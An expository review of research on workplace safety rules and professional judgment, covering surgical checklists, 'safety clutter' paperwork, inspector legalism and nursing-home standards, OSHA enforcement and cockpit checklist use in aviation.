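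One plausible reason random visits worked in California and not in Gujarat is that a Californian inspector who finds a missing guard can cite the firm and order it to fix the guard, even if the breach is small. In Gujarat an ordinary violation had almost no consequence. Another is that a guard, once fitted, keeps protecting people with no further effort from the firm, whereas a filter costs money every hour it runs. If the second reason is right, rules that specify equipment should work best for equipment that costs little to keep in place, such as a guardrail, and less well for a gas detector that needs regular calibration.

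With 818 workplaces, the researchers could detect a 9 percent change in claims for sprains, cuts and falls, but not a change in the chance of an explosion. The data don't rule out that a firm had fewer sprains after the inspection but paid less attention to its pressure vessels.

### Surgical checklists

A checklist is about as prescriptive as safety measures get, and surgeons are experts with a strong tradition of using their own judgment. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items on a single page. The team stops to go through them before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are simple checks, such as the patient's identity, antibiotics in the last hour, and the count of sponges and needles. Others require people to talk, as when everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon tells the team about any critical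 steps and how much blood the patient may lose. These items cannot replace judgment, because an expert has to supply their content.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patient outcomes before and after eight hospitals introduced a surgical safety checklist, in cities from Seattle and London to Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared patient outcomes over three months before and three months after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist. The province required hospitals to report publicly on their use of it.

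*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) used a stronger design, the stepped wedge. Five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals began without the checklist and adopted it one after another, in random order. For most of the study, some specialties were using it while others were not, so the researchers could separate its effect from any general improvement in care.

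| Study | Operations without / with the list | Patients with complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight hospitals | 3,733 / 3,955 | 11.0% → 7.0% | 1.5% → 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 109,341 / 106,370 | 3.86% → 3.82% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Haugen and colleagues, Norway | 2,212 / 2,263 | 19.9% → 11.5% | 1.6% → 1.0% |

The complication rates differ so much partly because the Norwegian and eight-hospital researchers looked for complications, while the Ontario figures came from administrative records, which miss many of them. The changes within each study are more informative. In Ontario, complications barely fell. The fall in deaths there could have been chance, though the results were also consistent with a true reduction of up to a fifth, but not with a reduction by half, as at the eight hospitals. In Norway, the fall in deaths could also have been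 chance, but the fall in complications was too large for that.

Some of the gap probably comes from the design of the first study, which had no comparison group and used volunteer hospitals whose staff knew that researchers were watching them. The death rate fell clearly at its four hospitals in poorer countries, from 2.1 to 1.0 percent, but the fall at the four in richer countries was too small to distinguish from chance. This fits the prediction that rules help most where a known hazard has been neglected. Before the checklist was introduced, only about a third of patients across the eight hospitals received all six of the basic safety steps that the researchers tracked. Afterwards, still only 57 percent did.

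Differences in the initial quality of care cannot fully explain the different results, since complications fell by about two fifths in Norwegian hospitals, where care was not poor to begin with. How people used the list may matter more. The eight hospitals and the Norwegian ones had local teams who trained staff and pressed them to use it. Ontario required hospitals to report whether they used the list, and they reported using it in more than 90 percent of operations, but nobody checked how they used it.

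Reports of checklist completion can be badly wrong. Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, had observers watch 142 operations at a children's hospital in Houston. The hospital's records showed that staff had completed the part of the checklist before the first cut every time, but the observers never saw a team complete all of it. On average, teams went through about 4 of the 13 items. Testing the paper-only claim requires this kind of comparison between records and work, and at that hospital the claim was right.

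Ontario's hospitals may have been box-ticking too, and the checklist might have worked there if staff had used it properly. This explanation is reasonable but hard to test, because reported compliance was so uniformly high that it can't be used to tell which hospitals used the checklist and which only filled it in. Researchers would need to observe operating rooms and check whether patients did better where teams really stopped and talked. Without that evidence, the possibility that the checklist does little for good hospitals explains the Ontario result equally well.

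These studies support the case for judgment less than its defenders might expect. If the checklist had distracted surgeons or made them stop thinking, complications should have risen in at least one of the three studies, but they rose in none. In Ontario, where the evidence of box-ticking is strongest, more than 100,000 operations with the checklist went about as well as those without it. Hospitals there may have followed the mandate mainly on paper, but any harm it did was too small to detect, apart from taking a few minutes of everyone's time at each operation.

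## How safety paperwork grows inside organizations

A surgical checklist takes a team a few minutes, but some workers face many such forms every day. One participant in a study of building sites reported spending more than 90 minutes each morning on overlapping forms before work could start, according to *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds*, a summary by AIHS, Australia's professional body for safety staff. In 2018 Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at Griffith University in Australia, and his colleagues coined the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and roles that firms keep in the name of safety but that do not make work safer.

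Most of what researchers know about clutter comes from interviewing and observing workers and managers, and from reading their firms' documents. These methods are good at showing how paperwork builds up and what people do with it, but much worse at showing whether anyone gets hurt as a result.

### How clutter builds up

Rae and his colleagues identified three ways clutter grows. *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as duplication, generalization and over-specification.

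Duplication means doing several things that serve the same purpose. For *Decluttering Safety*, Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in Australian construction, including contractors, clients, regulators and union officials. One, from an employers' association, said some method statements, the documents that set out how a crew will do a risky job, had grown to 60–90 pages. Nobody read them, the interviewee said, so firms also told crews to fill in a short hazard card covering the same risks, but kept the long documents.

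Generalization means applying a safety measure where the hazard is slight or absent. Dekker (2014), in *Employees*, quotes an Australian wildlife surveyor who had to wear a hard hat, long sleeves and steel-capped boots in treeless fields. Dekker points out that the extra clothing could bring on heat stroke sooner in that climate. Provan (2020), in *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, describes firms that used to require a written permit only for dangerous jobs and then extended permits to every job. Workers had to complete five or ten times as many, so they learned to fill them in quickly and stopped treating the dangerous jobs differently. If he is right, generalization wastes time and also removes a useful warning.

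Over-specification means describing a simple measure in far more detail than anyone needs. David Provan, a former safety manager who now runs a consultancy and does research at Griffith, came across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop. He and Rae described it to Australian inspectors in a talk, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020).

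Clutter accumulates because adding a form is easier than removing one. Every audit, meeting and accident gives someone a reason to add a procedure, but hardly anything prompts a firm to look for ones to drop. Anyone who suggests dropping one may seem not to care about safety, and will worry about being blamed if an accident follows. Provan describes a firm that made drivers submit a journey plan showing their route and rest stops. The firm later fitted its vehicles with live tracking, which an operations centre watched day and night, but drivers still had to fill in the form until he asked why. If a firm adds six forms a year and drops one, it will have 50 more after ten years, even if each made sense at the time.

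Safety paperwork can grow without a prescriptive law. The hazard cards, the journey plan and the permits for harmless jobs all seem to have been the firms' own ideas. One contractor told Lim and colleagues that nearly every client now sends an external auditor. His firm dealt with four or five a year, each with a different view of what its safety system should contain, so it constantly rewrote the system to satisfy them. Lim and colleagues also mention research by Hutchinson and others on "audit masquerade", in which audits give a firm a false sense of security. This fits the view that paperwork comes from auditing, although some interviewees also blamed regulators for paying too much attention to documents.

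Dekker, a psychologist who also works at Griffith, calls the wider trend the bureaucratization of safety, meaning that administrators who may be far from the work decide how an organization pursues safety. He cites an estimate that the number of safety statutes doubled between 1974 and 2008, while the regulations interpreting and applying them increased a hundredfold. That supports the critics of detailed rules, but he also reports growth in certification and private demand for it. The number of firms with a certified safety-management system more than doubled, from 26,222 in 2006 to 56,251 in 2009, and he says that firms increasingly demand such proof from each other. He also blames liability and insurance, the contracting out of dangerous work, and technology that makes it easier to monitor workers. Dekker concedes that regulation and standardization "have paid great safety dividends during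 the 20th century", but he argues that the gains from further bureaucracy have levelled off in many industries.

### Safety work and the safety of work

Firms may keep up activities that don't prevent injuries because those activities serve some other purpose. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish safety work, which is what an organization does to manage safety, from the safety of work, which is the prevention of injury. Provan saw builders work safely with almost no safety work when they dug a swimming pool at his house. When they hit a large rock, they stopped, talked it over, brought up a machine and planned how to move it. Yet when they learned what he did for a living, they told him he wouldn't see any safety there.

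Rae and Provan's model covers four kinds of safety work:

- **Social** safety work lets people show one another that they care, as when a meeting opens with a few minutes' talk about safety.
- **Demonstrated** safety work proves something to outsiders. A subcontractor may write a method statement mainly because the main contractor will ask for it.
- **Administrative** safety work keeps the management system going, through record-keeping, reports and document reviews.
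- **Physical** safety work changes the workplace itself, for example by putting up a guardrail.

They argue that safety work is "primarily a performance rather than goal-directed behavior". They do not mean that it is fraudulent. A firm can't easily show that its work is safe, since a year without accidents may be luck, so it shows that it does safety work instead. They also think the performance may be necessary, because without it a firm could not convince clients and regulators that it was doing enough, and might have to close. Meyer and Rowan made a similar point about organizations in general. If this is true, a manager who throws out useless forms may lose contracts.

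This model rests on argument and would be hard to refute, because one activity can be both a performance and useful. It is more informative to look at how people use a particular form. Provan visited a mine where workers were supposed to fill in a card before each job to help them spot hazards. The managers told him the cards worked because people filled them in. He and the managers went through about 8,000 cards, a month's worth, and found two that recorded a hazard. The same worker had filled in both on consecutive days, reporting a broken machine and putting off the job each time. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the job could wait no longer, so the worker did it anyway and went back to ticking the boxes.

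This is only one consultant's anecdote, and a worker who ticks every box may still have looked around first. The story also doesn't show that the card was useless. The worker noticed the hazard, wrote it down and twice made the safe decision. The failure came afterwards, when nobody acted on the card. Abolishing the cards would not have fixed the machine, but the firm might have repaired it if a supervisor had read them each evening.

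### Safety staff and the people who know the hazard

Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months and observed them for more than 240 hours. The staff spent their time on administrative, demonstrated and social safety work. They often couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve, and the researchers found no work aimed at reducing the risks to workers.

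These findings support the claim that much safety work stays on paper more than the claim that safety staff displace engineers. Line managers' objectives took priority over the safety staff's advice, and the staff found it hard to get physical changes made. They seem closer to the safety engineer in the defenders' account, who asks for guardrails without success, than to officials who overrule engineers. The sample of 12 is small, though, and junior on-site staff may well do more physical work.

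Experts can also lose influence when other people decide which kinds of knowledge count. Almklov, Rosness and Størkersen (2014), in *When safety science meets the practitioners*, used documents and interviews to trace how this happened on Norway's railways. For more than a century, railway safety had meant knowing about trains. Around 1960 the head of the state railway's safety office wrote a book about it that covered signals, shunting and keeping the line clear, and staff were proud of mastering the traffic rules. In recent decades railway managers adopted general safety-management principles that would suit almost any industry, and the people who ran the trains lost influence. Almklov and colleagues borrow the term "model monopoly" for a discussion in which only one side has mastered the concepts that count. In such a discussion, a signaller who knows why a junction is dangerous might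 still lose the argument to someone who can fill in a risk matrix.

In the railway's old safety regime, the many detailed rules supported expert judgment. Railway people had developed them over a century, partly by learning from accidents, and the rules recorded much of what they knew. A flexible, general approach that relied on standards and audits pushed this expertise aside.

Iszatt-White (2007), in *Catching them at it*, watched British road-maintenance crews and interviewed their managers. Head-office engineers wrote general method statements, foremen judged whether these suited the site, and the crews then made their own assessment. The firm required electricians to work in pairs, but a safety adviser suspected that one usually sat in the van reading the paper while the other worked. Managers could still tick the box for paired working, provided nobody checked closely.

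But Iszatt-White also found hazards that crews judged badly. Long use of vibrating tools can cause vibration white finger, a painful and disabling condition that takes years to appear. Men using pneumatic drills went without the anti-vibration gloves that the firm supplied, and told her that they had done the job for 20 years without trouble. People learn quickly about flying grit because it hurts at once, but experience gives them very little warning of damage that shows up a decade later. For such hazards, a rule requiring gloves may protect drillers better than their own judgment.

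Judgment can also continue alongside the paperwork but largely separate from it, as Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling suggests. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, report on three months that Havinga spent at a water company, including shifts with six repair crews, ten operators in all. The crews often stopped jobs they thought they shouldn't do, usually by passing them to a better-equipped crew. They saw this as finding the best way to do the work, not as a safety decision. Procedures sometimes made them think about stopping but rarely led them to do it. If one crew couldn't follow a procedure at a site, the next crew probably couldn't either, so passing on the job would achieve nothing. At this company, the paperwork neither replaced judgment nor helped it much. Havinga and colleagues suggest giving crews other ways to finish a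 job that they can arrange themselves.

### Shipping's safety-management code

Shipping shows how safety paperwork can grow when the law leaves the method to the firm. The International Safety Management Code, which the industry's international regulator adopted in 1993, is a management-based rule that requires shipowners to write their own safety procedures, document that crews follow them, and audit the results. It has been mandatory for coastal transport in Norway since 1998. Størkersen (2018) studied its effects there in *Bureaucracy overload calling for audit implosion*. She and her co-workers did fieldwork and interviewed 83 people, including regulators, managers and seafarers, about passenger vessels, cargo ships and live fish carriers.

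Størkersen found that paperwork grew at each step between the Code and the ship. Regulators do not control what a company's safety system contains, so they stopped inspecting quality directly and began auditing whether a system existed and whether the crew used it. Managers invested in safety because of the Code, but they also wanted to pass the audit. Many bought standardized systems that were easy to audit but too complicated for small coastal vessels. The ships' navigators had to turn these systems into instructions for the crew and keep the records. She concludes that simple, flexible rules do not lead to simple safety management when companies must also prove that they comply.

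Since the Code took effect, personal injuries on Norwegian coastal transport vessels have fallen, while ship accidents have risen. Størkersen thinks the Code may have contributed to both. It gave deckhands clear routines and more awareness of danger, which could explain the fall in injuries, but it also gave navigators a heavy load of documents that could have distracted them from sailing the ship. A captain told the researchers, "We've got the papers in order, but is it really better?" and said that ships still ran ashore just as often.

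This is the closest the fieldwork comes to testing the theory that documented checks and judgment compete for the same hours. The navigators, who did the paperwork, had less attention left for navigating, while the deckhands benefited from the checks without having to write them up. But the evidence for an effect on accidents is weak. Every vessel in the study was under the Code, so there is no comparison group, and changes in traffic, crew size or reporting could also have affected the accident numbers. The interviews make Størkersen's explanation plausible but cannot show how many groundings, if any, the paperwork caused.

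Almklov and colleagues reached similar conclusions about shipping from interviews with about 80 seafarers and around 300 hours of observation on cargo ships. They quote a seafarer from an earlier study who said that good seamanship was dying out because everything now had to go on a list. They analysed only the interviews that explicitly discussed the topic, which is reasonable for exploring an idea but doesn't show how common the complaint is. Størkersen also co-wrote this study, and both works draw on the same research project, so they are not independent evidence.

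### Whether clutter makes work more dangerous

In his 2020 talk, Provan said that clutter makes organizations less safe. Two months later, he and Rae were more careful. Rae told the inspectors that there is "very, very little specific evidence" linking safety work to the safety of work, and that some safety work certainly makes a difference. Rae's statement is closer to what researchers know.

In the latest construction study, Raheemy and colleagues held three focus groups with 29 experienced safety professionals and spent about 200 hours observing 11 building sites. They concluded that clutter usually comes from how people carry out an activity, not from the activity itself. A morning briefing may be useful at one site and wasteful at another, where the same crew hears about the same hazards at three meetings in a day. They sorted clutter into 11 types, many of which call for redesign rather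 than removal. One electrician told them, "I do not believe any of these help us be safe." Raheemy and colleagues say more evidence is needed to establish a causal link between clutter and serious injuries.

Like most of this research, their study records what people in the industry believe and do but doesn't compare injuries. Workers know how long a form takes and whether anyone reads it, but they can't see the accidents it prevented. Safety staff may not know what works either. Provan asked a safety team of about 150 people to rate how much each of about 25 of their firm's safety activities reduced risk, and more than half got a neutral score.

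The obvious way to test whether paperwork affects safety is to remove it from some sites and compare their injuries with those at sites that keep it. Lim and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested the effects of removing supposed clutter, and warn that firms could throw out something that protects people. At least one organization, Logan Water in Australia, has tried removing some paperwork. The Australian Water Association's *Unlocking increased productivity through safety decluttering* reports better productivity, workmanship and discussion of safety among crews there afterwards. This is encouraging, but it covers one programme of routine work, and better discussion of safety does not necessarily mean fewer injuries. Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, say that their field is stagnating for lack of empirical progress. They want researchers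 to study work instead of accidents, which should explain more about how paperwork affects people but won't show whether it causes deaths.

### Two models of workplace rules

Much of the disagreement about clutter comes from different views of what workplace rules are for. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed research published since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two models. In the top-down model, experts work out the safe way to do a job and write it down. Rules are fixed limits on workers' choices, and management's job is to stamp out violations. In the bottom-up model, the workers are the experts. Written rules can never cover every situation, so competence means being able to adapt them to the job at hand.

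Someone who holds the top-down model will blame the absent electrician in the van, while someone with the bottom-up model will ask whether the job needs two people. Either could be right. The top-down model fits the drillers without gloves well, and the bottom-up model fits the water crews. In some emergencies, applying the wrong model has severe consequences. Dekker quotes Hale and Borys on the Mann Gulch wildfire and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire, where some people who broke the rules survived and some who obeyed them died.

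Hale and Borys propose a middle position in which the firm keeps its written rules but treats them as unfinished. Workers help to write the rules and regularly tell their supervisors where they don't fit the job. The supervisors take this to the technical, safety and legal experts, who either change the rule or explain why it should stay. With this process, someone at the mine would have read the cards about the broken machine, and the drillers would have heard why they needed gloves. Firms would also have a regular occasion to remove rules, which they now lack. Hale and Borys present the framework as a proposal to test in the field. It works best for rules that the firm wrote itself. A builder can't rewrite a legal requirement that doesn't fit his site, and his room to adapt it depends largely on the inspector.

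## How strictly inspectors apply rules, and what that does

When a builder breaks a rule in a way that endangers nobody, one inspector will fine him and another will let it go. The first inspector is practicing regulatory legalism, which means enforcing the letter of a rule whether or not the breach matters for safety. If legalism is what turns safety work into paperwork, governments could fix the problem by changing how inspectors behave, without changing the rules.

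### The case against going by the book

Bardach and Kagan's *Going by the Book* (1982), which draws on extensive interviews about American regulation, is the classic criticism of legalistic enforcement. It traces legalism to the 1960s and 1970s. Until then, inspectors had relied mostly on persuasion and chosen which breaches to pursue. Reformers suspected that this made inspectors too friendly with firms, so legislators wrote statutes that gave inspectors less discretion. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, for instance, requires inspectors to issue citations for the violations they find, forbids most advance notice of a visit, and makes a penalty compulsory for any serious violation.

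The Act also created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which soon had critics on both sides. Levin's 1979 account, *Politics and Polarity*, describes supporters who wanted more rules, inspectors and fines. Opponents complained that OSHA zealously enforced requirements unrelated to real hazards and penalised even employers with exemplary safety records.

For Bardach and Kagan, a requirement is unreasonable if obeying it would not bring the intended benefit, or if the costs would clearly exceed the benefit. A rule can be sensible in general and unreasonable at a particular site. In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) describe an example they saw in a Chicago nursing home. A man and a woman in adjoining rooms shared a toilet, which was against the regulations, but neither could use it and moving either one would have caused distress. The inspector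 let it pass, but warned the managers that a colleague might not.

Bardach and Kagan argued that legalism does harm beyond imposing pointless requirements. An inspector who visits for a day depends on the staff to tell her about hazards the code doesn't cover. If what they say may end up in a citation, they will say as little as possible. Managers who think they have been treated unfairly do the minimum, contest every citation and pass their resentment on to others in the industry. In Bardach and Kagan's view, a good inspector overlooks small breaches and gets help with serious hazards in return.

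Interviews are good evidence that managers resent fines, but weaker evidence that fines make them less cooperative, because a manager who dislikes fines has good reason to say so. Bardach and Kagan accepted that some firms, the "bad apples", respond only to force. How much harm legalism does therefore depends on how many bad apples there are and whether inspectors can recognise them.

### Similar rules, different inspectors

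The political scientist Steven Kelman compared workplace safety policy in the United States and Sweden in *Regulating America, Regulating Sweden* (1981). He found that officials in both countries had written similarly protective rules, which he attributed partly to the values safety professionals shared. Enforcement differed much more. American inspectors looked for violations and punished them, while Swedish inspectors mostly gave advice and rarely sought a penalty.

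Swedish inspectors had similar rules and were not legalistic, which makes it hard to blame legalism on the rules. Braithwaite and Braithwaite report a similar mismatch in nursing homes, where British rules were more precise than American ones but British inspectors used more discretion. They suggest that Americans' greater distrust of the state explains the difference. Courts and interest groups that don't trust officials push them to follow formal procedures.

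The Swedish approach may not work elsewhere, however, because Swedish workers had strong unions and elected safety stewards who could stop dangerous work themselves. A mild inspector may be enough where someone on site can halt the job, but may be quite inadequate at a firm that fires anyone who complains.

### Thirty-one standards against five hundred rules

In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes. One was that staff should respect residents' dignity, and another was that the environment should be homelike. American inspectors were checking more than 500 federal rules by 1986, and in most states the state's own rules brought the total to over a thousand. Braithwaite and Braithwaite expected the Australian standards to be too vague for inspectors to apply consistently, and were embarrassed to describe them to American officials.

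To test this, their team sent an experienced nurse into each of 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria at the same time as the government's inspectors. Without discussing the standards during the visit, she and the inspectors separately rated each one as met, needing action or needing urgent action. Their agreement on a home's total score was 0.93, where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.96 after they compared notes. They gave the same rating for a homelike environment in 88 percent of homes.

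American researchers had also sent two teams to the same homes, with much worse results.

| Place | Homes | Timing of the two ratings | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 50 | Same visit | 0.93 on total score |
| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month apart | Both teams cited 8% of the 437 deficiencies |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day between visits | Second team cited 25% of the rules the first had cited |
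| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | Same visit | Both teams cited 58% of the deficiencies |

These figures overstate the gap, but a gap remains after discounting agreement that would arise by chance. The best American result came from the study in which both teams visited together, as in Australia. The measures also differ, because the Wisconsin figure ignores all the rules that neither team cited. If 500 rules applied, the teams treated about 96 percent of them the same way, mostly because both found nothing wrong. On a measure that discounts chance agreement, the Australian ratings for a homelike environment scored at least 0.77, while a rough calculation puts the Wisconsin teams below 0.2.

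A pilot in Wisconsin also suggests that the number of rules affects how well inspectors agree. Pairs of professionals rated nine homes on just 11 criteria and agreed fairly well, at 0.78, whereas American professionals did not agree when they had hundreds of rules to apply. The pilot's scores had almost no relation to the number of citations that government inspectors issued.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched 44 American and 59 Australian inspections to find out why. Nobody could keep a thousand rules in mind, and one inspector said, "We use 10 percent of them repeatedly." American teams discussed the problems they had noticed, searched for rules to cite, and then ticked "met" for everything else, often without having checked. One Chicago team found the food service so bad that a specialist was needed, so the team marked all the dietary rules as met until a dietician could come two weeks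 later. The Australians could go through all 31 standards together, listing the evidence for and against each, and then had to justify their ratings to the home's managers.

The long list of rules gave inspectors more discretion, although it was meant to limit it. They could cite a single problem under one rule, several or none, depending on how hard they thought the home had been trying.

This complicates the defenders' claim that detailed rules are predictable. Two inspectors with a tape measure will agree about one guardrail, but they may disagree about a building site if each has time to check only a tenth of the code and they check different tenths. Having fewer rules might help as much as having broader ones. The study can't separate the two effects because the Australian standards were both fewer and broader.

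Inspectors can also agree with one another and still miss hazards. American inspectors followed a set procedure for watching nurses hand out medicines, and often found errors in 10 percent of doses or more. Australian inspectors had no such procedure and consistently missed these errors. Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that the problems the Australians reliably found were ones that "shallow digging" could expose. The detailed procedure was better at finding this hazard, which matters for the thesis because a wrong dose can kill.

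The study's 50-home test measured whether inspectors agreed with each other, not whether residents got better care. Even so, the study has gained a reputation for showing that care improved. The Star Tribune, describing a book by the American lawyer Philip Howard, reported that Australian homes "improved measurably" once staff could think for themselves.

### Ritualism

Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007), in *Regulating Aged Care*, call the larger problem ritualism. Borrowing from the sociologist Robert Merton, they define it as accepting the official means of reaching a goal while losing all focus on the goal. A box-ticking manager may know that his records are meaningless, but ritualism also includes sincere people who have stopped asking what the records are for. Inspectors, lawyers and politicians can be ritualistic too.

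After an earlier inspection, one American home had to add goals to its residents' care plans, so staff wrote easy ones, such as "Smoke in room only 3 days a week." Elsewhere, if inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, staff wheeled in sleeping residents to raise the number. An administrator told the researchers that "paper compliance" would fool most inspectors on most standards.

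Braithwaite and colleagues explain how such rules multiply. A home that gets a worse rating than its neighbour complains that the standard is vague. Consumer groups also want it tightened because they fear that nobody can enforce a vague standard. Lawyers and scientists are trained to prefer precision, and a politician facing a scandal can easily offer a new rule. Inspectors rarely get extra time to check the new rule, so they check the older ones less carefully. The pressure for more rules comes from the industry as well as its critics, so it is hard to blame on overzealous regulators.

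The home with the silly goals also had rodent droppings, untrained staff and no medication records for a month. Its inspectors thought it should probably close, but they took only weak action because a lawyer for another home had recently given them a gruelling time and they did not want to go through that again. Their procedures were legalistic, but their lenient enforcement left the residents in danger.

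### Capture and penalties

Inspectors who cooperate with firms may come to see things as the firms do, which is known as regulatory capture. In October 1995, the year *The Politics of Legalism* appeared, John Braithwaite wrote to his co-authors that the Australian system was beginning to look like "a classic captured regime". He saw no serious enforcement, and some nursing homes had gone more than three years without a visit. He and his co-authors later judged that Australia had recovered much of what it lost.

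Inspectors can also leave hazards in place under a detailed code. The Cato Institute's *Abolishing OSHA* describes the Pymm Thermometer Company, where inspectors first overlooked deadly working conditions and then let serious hazards remain for more than five years. OSHA officials often cut fines sharply to encourage firms to fix problems quickly. The Cato Institute, which favours free markets, uses the case to argue for abolishing the agency, but a defender of strict rules could equally use it to argue for enforcing them.

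Studies of penalties give some support to strict enforcement. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) report from their earlier work on American manufacturing in 1992–98 that inspections with penalties prevented injuries at smaller workplaces, especially non-union ones with fewer than 100 workers, but not at workplaces with more than 250. Fined firms are not a random sample, so this evidence is weaker than that from California's randomly assigned inspections, which also reduced injuries. The pattern fits the prediction that enforcement helps most where nobody else is looking after safety.

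Morantz's *Has Devolution Injured American Workers* compared construction in states that enforce workplace safety law themselves with construction in states where OSHA enforces it. State inspectors used citations and fines more sparingly. Stricter federal enforcement was associated with fewer injuries but more deaths, so the results don't clearly favor either strict or lenient enforcement. Deaths are rare enough that their number can vary for many reasons, and the states also differ in other ways.

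*Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1991) examined whether nursing home managers' fear of punishment predicted compliance. It found partial support for the idea that managers comply if they expect inspectors to detect a breach, but none for the idea that they respond to the likelihood or severity of the penalty. The available penalties covered only a narrow range, so heavier ones might have worked. Managers may also comply out of shame or because they think the rules are legitimate, motives that *Motivating Management* (2005) lists from other research.

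### Responsive regulation

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) is the best-known attempt to combine persuasion and punishment, and it uses some of the nursing-home data. It describes enforcement as a pyramid. At the wide base, the inspector tries to persuade. If the firm does not respond, she moves up to a warning letter, then to civil penalties, criminal charges and finally loss of its licence. When the firm cooperates again, she moves back down.

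The reasoning is that no single approach works with every firm. Constant punishment alienates firms that would have done the right thing, and constant persuasion lets the others cheat. An inspector who starts with trust and reacts to what the firm does doesn't need to know in advance which kind it is. Having severe penalties as a last resort also makes her persuasion more effective, because managers know what will follow if they ignore her.

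This neatly solves the problem of the diligent and neglectful firms, but it is hard to carry out. Loyens and colleagues cite research showing that firms tend to see inspectors as more punitive than the inspectors intend, so a manager may take friendly advice as a threat. They also list inconsistent decisions as a risk, citing May and Wood (2003), who studied building inspectors and homebuilders in the United States. May and Wood found that an inspector's style had no direct effect on builders' compliance, but had an indirect one through what builders learned about the code and how willing they were to cooperate. May and Winter (1999) found in *Regulatory enforcement and compliance* that enforcement agencies' choices affected Danish farmers' compliance with environmental rules more than individual inspectors' styles did.

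Responsive regulation also works badly where a single hidden failure can kill many people. An inspector who starts with persuasion assumes she will have time to move to tougher measures if persuasion fails. She also needs to find out whether the firm did as she asked, which is easy for a missing guardrail and hard for a badly maintained safety valve.

### Too few inspectors to be legalistic

Legalism and responsive regulation both need inspectors, and the United States has very few. OSHA has 5.0 inspectors per million workers, the lowest ratio in at least 45 years, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*. At that rate, visiting every workplace once would take 191 years. The figures come from the April 2026 report of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, which wants more inspectors. In Texas it would take 215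 years, according to the Austin Labor Council. People's World's *Dire news today, April 28, on Workers Memorial Day* reports that President Trump proposed cutting OSHA's budget by a further $50 million, to $582 million, for the year starting in October 2026.

These averages make dangerous workplaces look more neglected than they are, because OSHA concentrates on hazardous industries and responds to deaths and complaints. For an ordinary employer, though, the chance of a visit is tiny. Suppose a firm saves $10,000 a year by leaving out a safeguard and would lose $25,000 if an inspector found out. Leaving it out would lose money if inspectors came every year, but with one visit in 191 years, the expected loss is only about $130 a year. The penalty would have to exceed $1.9 million for the risk of being caught to justify buying the safeguard on its own.

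Such long gaps between visits harm responsive regulation more than legalism. An inspector who rarely visits can still issue a citation, but she can't build trust, check whether the firm kept its promises or escalate step by step. She also never learns enough about the firm to judge which breaches are harmless.

The decline in inspectors could help test whether legalistic inspectors are the main cause of the paperwork. If they are, American employers should be keeping fewer safety records now than when inspectors were more common.

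## Written procedures and expert judgment in commercial aviation

Airline flying suggests that detailed rules don't always drive out judgment. Airlines prescribe how pilots set the flaps, who speaks at which altitude and often the exact words, and examiners ride along to check. Airline pilots are also experts, and their passengers very rarely die. IATA (2026), the airlines' international trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal and killed 394 people on board, more than three quarters of them in two crashes. Airlines had one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016.

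This is good evidence that detailed procedures and very safe work can go together. It is weaker evidence that the procedures made the work safe, because engines and navigation improved too, and there is no large airline without written procedures to compare against. IATA reports that airlines on its safety audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for the rest. But IATA runs the audit, and the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, turboprops had about four times the accident rate of jets, so unaudited airlines would look worse if they flew more turboprops, even with equally good procedures.

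### What observers saw in the cockpit

American regulations require airlines to provide cockpit checks so that pilots don't have to rely on memory, and crews "shall follow" them. Usually the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory, then one reads out each item on a list while the other checks it and answers. For *Cockpit Checklists*, Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews from the cockpit's spare seat on 72 flights. At night some pilots took out the card but left the light off and recited the list. Others touched the card without picking it up, called several items at once, or answered without looking. Crews were more likely to take shortcuts when the list was long.

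Even highly trained experts can treat a checklist as box-ticking, and people can die as a result. American investigators named misuse of a checklist as a probable cause of three airline accidents within 25 months in the late 1980s. In two of them, the crew tried to take off without setting the flaps.

In *On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures*, Degani and Wiener (1994) drew on more than 200 flights with three airlines to examine why pilots depart from procedure. Some pilots were bored or joking, some thought they knew a better way, and others found the procedure a nuisance. Above 25,000 feet, a pilot left alone in the cockpit had to wear an oxygen mask, but many didn't wear one because it was uncomfortable and hard to put away afterwards. One first officer complied by levelling off at 25,000 feet until the captain came back, which wasted fuel. Some crews released the parking brake and set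 it again before they were ready to leave, because the aircraft recorded its departure time from the brake. This is gaming, or meeting a measured target in a way that defeats its purpose, and it could have injured someone on the ground.

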